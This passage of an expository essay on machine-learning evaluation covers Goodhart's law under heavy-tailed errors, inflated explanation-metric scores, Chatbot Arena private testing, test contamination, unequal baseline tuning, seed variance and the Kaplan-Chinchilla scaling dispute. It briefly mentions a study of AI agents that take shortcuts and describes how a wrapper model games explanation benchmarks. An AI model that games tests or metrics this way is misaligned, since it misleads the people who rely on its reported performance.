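| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

(Here the normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the chance that the power-law error exceeds x falls in proportion to x^−2.5.)

With normal errors, the higher the bar, the better it separates good candidates from bad ones. With exponential errors, good candidates' advantage over bad ones stays the same as the bar rises, so past a certain point further selection achieves nothing. With power-law errors, which have a thick tail, the advantage disappears as the bar rises. Only candidates with huge errors clear a high bar, and the difference between a perfect and a worthless candidate is small compared with those errors. The average G of the survivors first rises, then falls back to 0.5,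 the same as for a random choice.

With errors like these, even an excellent metric may not justify strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if M and G have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. If the target instead has a thicker tail than the error, the metric becomes almost perfect among the top scorers. Strict selection would therefore work well in research if a few ideas are vastly better than all the others and the metric's errors are more modest.

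Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the target. They call the effect benign if the correlation between metric and target fades among the top scorers but the target still reaches its maximum, as it does with normal errors. It is weak if the target stalls below its maximum, and strong if more selection drives the target down to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scorers, so their power-law case is strong by the old definition and weak by the new one.)

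In the 2025 paper's example of the strong effect, the worst candidates tend to have the largest errors. The expected target then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the bar and a higher b means a thinner tail. Raising the bar tenfold cuts the expected target by a factor of 100 if b is 3 and 10,000 if b is 5. Thinner tails make things worse here, which reverses the earlier pattern. A plausible counterpart in research is a programming mistake that lets test answers into the training data, which can give a worthless method a nearly perfect score.

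Both papers prove results about assumed distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi ask for studies of how common thick tails are in practice, so researchers can't yet use the theory to determine which case applies to a particular benchmark.

### Perfect scores for the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tested how far they could raise a metric without improving anything. Many explanation methods highlight the words in a text that supposedly led a model to its answer. To check whether those words really mattered, researchers delete them and see whether the model becomes less confident:

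comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

If a model is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed, the score is the difference, 0.3. A companion metric, sufficiency, measures the model's confidence when it is given only the highlighted words.

Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to recognise texts with missing words, which don't look like ordinary texts, and wrapped it around an existing model. On ordinary text, the wrapper passed on the model's own answer. When the highlighted words were missing, it reported zero confidence in that answer. On a set of film reviews, the wrapper raised one explanation method's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations on ordinary reviews. Random highlighting rose from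 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method in that comparison scored without the wrapper.

Hsia and colleagues also beat EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to catch explanations that merely encode the model's answer. They "explained" each prediction with words that are typical of positive or negative reviews in general. With ten such words, EVAL-X's judge model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier. The gap was within the ten-point margin they had set for explanations to pass as genuine.

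The study shows that researchers could have competed for better scores without producing better explanations, though it doesn't show that anyone had cheated in this way. Hsia and colleagues sensibly propose that serious efforts to raise a benchmark score should necessarily bring the improvement people want. They don't regard such efforts as gaming if people follow the rules, since benchmarks are meant to encourage them. They think ImageNet met this standard, because lowering the error rate took real advances in computer vision.

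### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that certain companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one with the best result. For January to March 2025, it counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

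To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, and their scores equally noisy, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

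Luck of this kind should wear off if the published version keeps collecting votes, but the advantage of having more data lasts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models had received less than a third between them. They then trained a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test set of similar requests from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

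The paper discloses that most of its authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete in the Arena. Its simulations of the advantage from private testing are also hard to rely on, since one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and another reports about 50 from twenty. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulations. Part of the advantage is also real, because a company that tests many different versions will probably find one that voters like better, though that version may not be better in other respects.

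### Test questions and test tasks

Contamination means that test data have influenced a model before the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, describes several ways this can happen. Related examples may end up in both the training and test data, or the training data may contain near-duplicates of test examples that a search for identical text misses. Researchers can also evaluate models on the same held-out data repeatedly and learn about it from the scores without training on it.

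Language models train on so much of the web that contamination can easily happen by accident. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* recounts that GPT-4, a model from 2023, easily solved programming problems from contests held before September 2021 but struggled with newer ones. According to the news site The Decoder, *Task Contamination* (2023) found that 12 models did significantly better on datasets older than their training data. Newer tests may simply be harder, so these results suggest contamination but don't prove it.

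It is difficult to detect from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on test questions. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) trained a model on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then used the model's behaviour to try to tell them apart from 500 others. Accuracy was 51% after one pass through the training questions, barely better than chance, and 80% after ten. Developers with access to the training data can instead compare that data with the test directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

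Such checks only find leaked questions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) distinguishes leakage from relatedness, where a model has practised a similar kind of task without seeing any of the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of practice matters. They took 56 language models that had supposedly been through pretraining only, and fitted a formula to their accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

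accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computing power used for pretraining, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computing power. The cutoff is November 2023 because developers began around then to mention adding practice material, such as questions with answers, to the pretraining data.

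Next, they gave all 56 models the same additional training on relevant material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. As a check, they recreated the advantage by giving this training to only some copies of the older models, then removed it by training both groups.

| Advantage in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
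|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal extra training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Leaked questions probably don't explain the pattern. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage in the usual format, in which a model never sees the answer options side by side. They gained one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the same questions into multiple-choice tests like MMLU, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests.

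The extra training also changed the ranking. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider such practice cheating, and a model that has practised arithmetic problems really is better at them. But the practice undermines the inference that newer pretraining methods made better use of computing power. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that, on reasoning tasks, the result of their remedy depends heavily on which data researchers use for the extra round of training, and proposes a method that needs no training set.

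### Why ImageNet held up

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images for nearly a decade. Even so, the ranking barely changed on the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, although accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* divides the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

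The adaptivity gap is the advantage models have on the particular images researchers used for tuning, which is the part Goodhart's law would predict. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder. Sampling error could account for only about one point, because the new set had 10,000 images.

Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas a large adaptivity gap should have made them lose more, because more tuning had gone into them. AlexNet (2012) fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model (2018) fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across all the models, each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ones. In the same comparison for the smaller benchmark CIFAR-10, each point corresponded to 1.7. The difficulty of the images strongly affected the scores. When the team used only the candidate images that online workers had most consistently matched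 to the label, average accuracy was two points higher than on the original test. The experiment can't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, but this would not have affected the ranking.

The size of luck's effect on scores, relative to the gaps between models, explains much of this. The original test used 50,000 images, so chance moves a good model's accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Even the luckiest of 10,000 equally good models would gain less than one point, while the best model was 26 points ahead of AlexNet. In Chatbot Arena, luck could move a model by 20 rating points, and four models were within 17 points of each other. The same amount of competition can therefore leave one ranking nearly intact and reorder parts of another.

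People who use feedback from a test set systematically can gain more than this calculation allows. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why that didn't happen. Researchers may have reacted only to clear improvements on the best result so far, which limits how much they can learn about the test images. Or the models may have been too similar for tuning to favour some of them much over others. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If it was the models' similarity that limited overfitting to the test set, that protection might weaken when researchers compete with a very different kind of method.

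The shared training images also helped, because nobody could get ahead on ImageNet by choosing training data closer to the test, as developers of language models can. The extra round of training that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose partly restores equal conditions, but only if researchers can fine-tune every system being compared, which may not be possible with a method from outside the current paradigm.

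## Gains that vanish under a fair comparison

A new method can beat its baseline on a valid metric and clean test data without being any better. This happens when the researcher gives the new method an advantage. They may have spent far more time tuning it than the baseline, given it a larger network, or stopped after a lucky run. Both scores are then correct, but the difference between them doesn't come from the idea the paper presents.

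Researchers in many fields have gone back to check whether reported gains hold up under a fair comparison. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) sorts the failures described in 107 such reviews. It divides them mainly into failures of internal validity, which concerns a comparison on one benchmark, and external validity, which concerns whether the result carries over to other data or to the real task.

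| Failure | Validity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementations differ | Internal | Two versions of the same algorithm scored nearly 2,000 and 500 on a simulated control task |
| The test set has errors | Internal | 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training set |
| Researchers reuse the test set | Internal | Little harm found on ImageNet or in over 100 online competitions |
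| The baseline is inadequate | Internal | A document search method from 2004 beat every neural method up to 2019 |
| The metric doesn't fit the task | External | Human judges sometimes rank translations differently from the standard automatic score |
| The dataset doesn't fit the task | External | A model recognised collapsed lungs by the chest drains of patients already in treatment |

Inadequate baselines came up in one field after another, from recommender systems to clinical prediction, and the usual cause was unequal tuning.

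### Fifty settings against one

Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's internal numbers.

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each method's accuracy across randomly chosen settings follows a normal distribution with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and keeps the best. The highest of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the new method reaches about 74.5%. The baseline's score depends on how many settings the researcher tries for it.

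| Settings tried for the baseline | Baseline's expected accuracy | New method's apparent gain | How often the new method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 4.5 points | 98% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 2.2 points | 91% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 1.4 points | 83% |
| 50 | 74.5% | 0 | 50% |

A gain of this kind is harder to detect than one that comes from a lucky measurement. The chosen setting really is better than the average setting, so anyone who reruns the new method on fresh data will get about 74.5% again. Someone has to tune the baseline to find out that it can also reach that score.

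### Two old methods that caught up

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, a 1997 network design that reads text one word at a time, with two newer designs that had overtaken it on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. The newer designs were the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had found. Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of adjustable parameters and used an automatic tuner to set the learning rate and several other hyperparameters. The table gives test perplexities (lower is better) for models with about 24 million parameters.

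| Design | As published | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, was now the best. Its lead was larger on a second collection, Wikitext-2, where it scored 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the highway network. On a third, the LSTM and the highway network were nearly tied, with NAS slightly behind. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than earlier researchers had tuned the LSTM, which is hard to avoid when people develop a new model.

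They also retrained the best models with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) to check whether the tuner had merely found lucky runs. Perplexity varied by about 0.4 to 0.5, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was robust. The LSTM's lead over NAS on the Penn Treebank was 1.4, just above that threshold. Today's language models aren't based on any of the three designs, so ranking them had little lasting value.

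Metric learning had a longer series of doubtful gains. The "metric" here is a distance between images. A network learns to place similar images close together, for instance so that people can search a catalogue by photograph. Most papers in the field propose new loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. Many of these papers reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

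*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 13 loss functions, using the same network, 50 rounds of tuning on data separate from the test set, and ten final training runs for each. On photographs of birds, the top search result for a loss from 2006 was the right species 68.1% of the time, more often than for any of the newer losses. On cars, the 2006 loss reached 81.8%, compared with 85.5% for the best newer method, and on product photographs 73.1%, compared with 76.2%. The newer methods had therefore brought some progress on two of the three datasets, but far less than their papers had claimed.

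Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline numbers to a paper from 2016. Its version of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 gave 16 pairs out of a possible 496. Most later papers copied the poor result instead of running the old method again. Some also compared methods that ran on different networks. One widely cited paper from 2017 compared its own method on ResNet50 with rivals on GoogleNet, although ResNet50 was already 7.6 points better on the bird photographs before any metric learning.

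Differences in implementation can also lead researchers to credit the wrong idea. PPO, an algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), outperformed its predecessor TRPO. It had a new central formula, but its code also included other refinements, such as a different way of scaling rewards. According to Liao and colleagues, PPO without the refinements did worse than TRPO with them. The new formula helped when both algorithms had the refinements or neither did, but less than the refinements did.

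### Faster training, against a slow baseline

Similar problems have affected recent research on pretraining, where they matter more because pretraining takes most of the computing power that goes into a large language model. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have reported alternatives that are 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

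*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) compares AdamW with ten other optimizers. Several earlier papers had run their AdamW baseline with settings from the published 2020 recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the other optimizers.

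For the comparison itself, Wen and colleagues started each optimizer from a configuration close to its inventors' own. They then varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. They did so for six combinations of model size and amount of data, then retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values shifted between these combinations. To express a result as a speedup, they fitted AdamW's loss L to the amount of training data D:

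L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

They used this curve to find how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss. If the other optimizer used 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3. No optimizer's speedup exceeded 1.4, and the best reached only about 1.1 on the largest models tested. The developers of Soap, one of these optimizers, had tuned AdamW separately in their own paper, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 came closest to the measured result.

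Careless comparisons can hide real progress as well as create false gains. Using identical settings for every method would also have been unfair, because the methods need different amounts of weight decay, a hyperparameter that pulls the network's weights towards zero. The best value was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a rival called Lion. Another rival, Kron, needed about 0.5 to beat AdamW, so a researcher who tested it with AdamW's settings would have rejected a better optimizer.

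Even careful re-tests can disagree. A parallel study by Semenov and colleagues found that Mars, a variant of AdamW, beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each adjustment. Semenov and colleagues mostly used small batches, which suit a few processors, while Wen and colleagues' hardware favoured large ones. If this is right, each ranking holds for a particular kind of machine.

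A re-test also covers only the versions of a method that exist at the time. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reused the earlier study's AdamW baseline to test a modified Muon that keeps the size of the network's weight matrices fixed. The modified version was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW on models with 1.2 billion parameters, where ordinary Muon had been about 10% faster.

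### Thirty questions and a single run

Chance affects scores most on small tests. The AIME mathematics competition has 30 questions a year, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same model gets different questions right each time.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on tests of this kind had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Switching to a different computing cluster could raise or lower a model's score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

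They then re-tested models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The models in the table all started from R1-Distill, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one. Each figure is the average percentage of correct answers over ten runs, followed by the standard deviation.

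| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

At a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two runs of R1-Distill would differ by about 7 points or more in roughly a third of cases. STILL-3's lead of 6 points on the 2024 questions shrank to less than 2 on the 2025 ones. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks.

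This result concerns one small model that already reasoned well for its size. Reinforcement learning helped much more when it started from models that had only been through pretraining. It raised one such model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%. The version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. The gains from training on larger models' written solutions also held up well. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

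The paper's broad conclusion that reinforcement learning brings only modest gains has not held up. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the technique as standard and its gains as substantial, but leaves open whether it teaches models anything new or mainly brings out abilities they already have. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* supports the second view for several models. Fine-tuned versions of one model beat the original by 27 points on average, but most of that lead disappeared once the original had also adapted to the form of the task.

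### Choosing the tasks

Researchers can compare two methods with equal care and still influence the result through their choice of tests. Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% of papers in a random sample of 103 from leading conferences used three datasets or fewer.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) examined how much the choice of tasks affects a benchmark's rankings. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different versions of the top three.

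The six winners may have been almost equally good, since most of the models were variations on one design. Small differences in score would then be enough to reorder them. This would fit the stable rankings on ImageNet, where the models were much further apart. About 49 of the 55 models never won, so the choice of tasks did not make the outcome arbitrary. But a paper usually claims a small lead over close competitors, and such a lead can easily depend on which tasks are chosen.

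Rankings also disagreed on vision and game benchmarks. On a benchmark of 19 visual tasks, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and for some tasks the correlation was negative. In a set of Atari games, models ranked differently depending on whether researchers used the average or the median score, because programs score far higher than people in a few games, which pulls up the average.

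Researchers rarely choose their benchmarks freely. Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers ask for results on whichever benchmark has become customary, even if it suits the method badly. Seven of the tasks in the older GLUE benchmark require a model to compare two pieces of text, which favours networks that can process both together. They argue that the field might have put more work into other designs if the benchmark had used equally plausible tasks of another kind. This is speculation, but re-testing published methods would miss any such harm, because a method that did badly on the customary tasks may never have been published.

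### What the remedies cost

The obvious remedy is to tune every method equally. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that a strong AdamW baseline needs, from the learning rate to numerical precision. Trying every combination of just three values for nine settings would take 3⁹, or 19,683, training runs. Automatic tuners need far fewer, but Melis and colleagues still used about 1,500 trials to tune a single small model. Tuning is becoming easier to delegate. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), which re-examines training a model on other material before ordinary text, used a tuner based on a language model. The paper also redesigned the control, because earlier studies had restarted the optimizer partway through the control's training.

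It is less clear what equal tuning means. Suppose the new method in the earlier example still averages 70%, but its accuracy varies between settings by 3 points instead of 2. The two methods tie on average with one setting each, but with 50 each, the new method reaches 76.7% and the baseline 74.5%. A laboratory that can try 50 settings should choose the new method, while someone who can try only one has no reason to prefer it. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), which reports on a competition between 13 training algorithms, found that Muon benefited considerably more from separate tuning for each task than some of its rivals did. A ranking therefore depends on how much tuning the organisers allow. Giving each method the same number of trials also does not make up for the years of tuning that have already gone into an established method.

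Rerunning a test usually takes little compute, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Repeating the training is much harder, since ten pretraining runs take ten times as much compute as one. Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but the 30 questions may still happen to suit that model. Only adding questions reduces that error, and halving it takes four times as many.

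A more radical proposal is to stop treating a higher score as the main evidence for a method. In the position paper *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asks researchers to state an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" (a pattern that should appear if the idea is right), and design an experiment to look for it. Reviewers would judge whether the experiment could have refuted the idea, and would not reject a paper mainly because it sets no record. This would let researchers with little computing power test a new idea on a small model before anyone has spent years tuning it.

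The paper works through a hypothetical study of whether language models stick more closely to a topic when the prompt is longer. If they do, the similarity between prompt and output should rise with the prompt's length. The experiment tests several openly available models on prompts of 10 to 200 tokens taken from 200 private documents. The proposed cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate the words of a text to one another, so the control is an older kind of network without it.

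Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges the objection that researchers may unconsciously adjust such an experiment until it confirms their story, and answers that explicit predictions and controls can make it at least as rigorous as a benchmark. How rigorous it is depends on the controls. The older network in the example differs from the others in more than attention, and it might fail to show the pattern because it writes poorly at any length. To rule this out, the researchers would have to train and tune it until it wrote about as well as the other models, which is the same work a fair baseline requires. Even then, the experiment would show that the idea describes something real, but not whether a method based on it would outperform the existing one.

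## Results that change with the size of the experiment

Even if researchers tune both methods equally well, their comparison only covers the model sizes they tried. These are usually small, because large models cost too much to train more than once. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a well-proportioned model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) takes 1/4,761 of the computing power that DeepMind used to train Gopher, which has 280 billion. A laboratory can therefore try thousands of ideas on small models for the price of one full-sized run, then build the large model with whatever worked best.

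This is sensible if the ideas rank the same way as models grow, but sometimes the ranking changes. An idea's advantage can also shrink with model size, as the speedups over AdamW did in Wen and colleagues' comparison of optimizers.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose researchers fit a scaling law to each of two methods, where C is computing power in arbitrary units:

loss of method A = 3.0 × C^−0.05

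loss of method B = 3.6 × C^−0.06

Method B starts out worse, but its loss falls faster.

| C | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1.89 | 2.07 |
| 10⁶ | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| 10⁸ | 1.194 | 1.192 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 10¹² | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The curves cross where C^0.01 = 3.6/3.0, which gives C = 1.2^100, or about 83 million. A team that tests both methods at C = 10⁶ will correctly find that A is better, but that ranking will be wrong for every model that uses more than about 80 times as much computing power. Beyond the crossing, B's advantage grows with C. To match B's loss at C = 10¹⁰, A needs 2.6 times as much computing power, and at C = 10¹² it needs 6.5 times as much.

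A careful team could anticipate the crossing, since B's deficit shrinks from 0.18 at C = 10⁴ to 0.07 at C = 10⁶. But predicting where the curves cross requires very precise estimates of the exponents. If B still had a loss of 1.57 at C = 10⁶ but an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.06, the curves would cross at about C = 6.9 × 10⁹, more than 80 times the original value. Random variation between training runs, or slightly worse tuning at one of the sizes, could easily change the estimated exponent by 0.005.

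### How to spend a hundred times more compute

The most expensive known mistake of this kind concerned the size of language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Most were Transformers, the network design behind today's language models. With enough data, the loss depended on the number of parameters N, and with a large enough model, it depended on the number of training tokens D:

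L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

N_c and D_c are fitted constants. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so each doubling lowers it by about 5%.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for data. Hoffmann and colleagues later put both exponents at about 0.5. If a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and now has 100 times as much computing power, the first result recommends about 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens, while the second recommends about 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens.

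| Advice | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 billion | 69 billion | 2.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 billion | 200 billion | 20 |

Developers followed the earlier advice for about two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

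Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size in three ways. The most direct was to fix a computing budget and spend it on models of different sizes. Small models then get a lot of data and large ones very little, and the lowest loss lies somewhere in between. They repeated this for nine budgets and traced how the best size moved. Another of the three methods fitted a single formula to all the results:

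L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a limited model and for limited training. When this formula is minimised for a fixed C = 6ND, the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If both penalties shrink at the same rate, the exponent is 0.5. The three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The lowest value was partly due to a fitting problem. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partially reconstructed the data, and its corrected constants imply an exponent of 0.51.

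To test the prediction, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much data, using the same computing power. On the MMLU knowledge test, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. This was only one comparison at full size, but later work confirmed that the new proportions of parameters to data produce better models.

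The original curves did not reveal the mistake, since Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from their power laws, some of which spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. But they warned that the formulas would eventually contradict each other, because the training data would grow too slowly to allow the predicted loss. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ operations), give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Gopher's training took 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so the industry was soon relying on the formulas at about the size where Kaplan and colleagues expected them to fail.

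### What went wrong in the small runs

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the disagreement between the two laws to which parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because without them, models with different numbers of layers fell neatly on one curve.

The table needs a row for every token in the vocabulary, however small the rest of the model is. It therefore makes up most of a tiny model and almost none of a large one. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the models in the Chinchilla study:

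total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N excludes the embeddings. If N is 1 million, the total is about 5.7 million, and embeddings make up 83% of it. If N is 1 billion, they make up less than 5%. Between these two models, the counted size grows 1,000-fold but the total only about 180-fold, so the best model size seems to grow faster than it really does.

They then used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the fitted constants they used. They also trained five very small models. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

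In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older procedure with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected it step by step.

| Procedure | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
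| Also lowering the learning rate on a schedule fitted to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size instead, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The table starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88, then adjusted it for batch size.)

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many of the small models should have finished training before it ended, but they had to continue past it to learn properly. This inflated the amount of data that seemed best for small models, so the best amount seemed to grow only slowly with model size.

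Batch size caused a similar problem. With a fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the smallest models got only a few hundred updates before their computing budget ran out. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right exponent, but they were apparently wrong to attribute the earlier one to the learning rate schedule. Correcting the schedule only moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final experiment reached 0.50 without any such schedule.

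The two accounts are compatible. Pearce and Song were explaining the adjusted figure of 0.73, which already allowed for batch size. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept their tuned optimizer but brought back the old warmup and the old way of counting.

Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 but made little difference to large ones. The old procedure was therefore unfair to small models, in the same way that comparing a new method with a neglected baseline is unfair to the baseline. This made increasing model size look like a better use of computing power than it was.

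Porian and colleagues' results are also good evidence that small experiments can work. Their final fit predicted that the best model would be within 15% of Chinchilla's size, and their runs for it, including the tuning, used less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's computing power. However, they knew which answer they were trying to reproduce. Without Hoffmann and colleagues' larger models, they might have had no reason to suspect the warmup.

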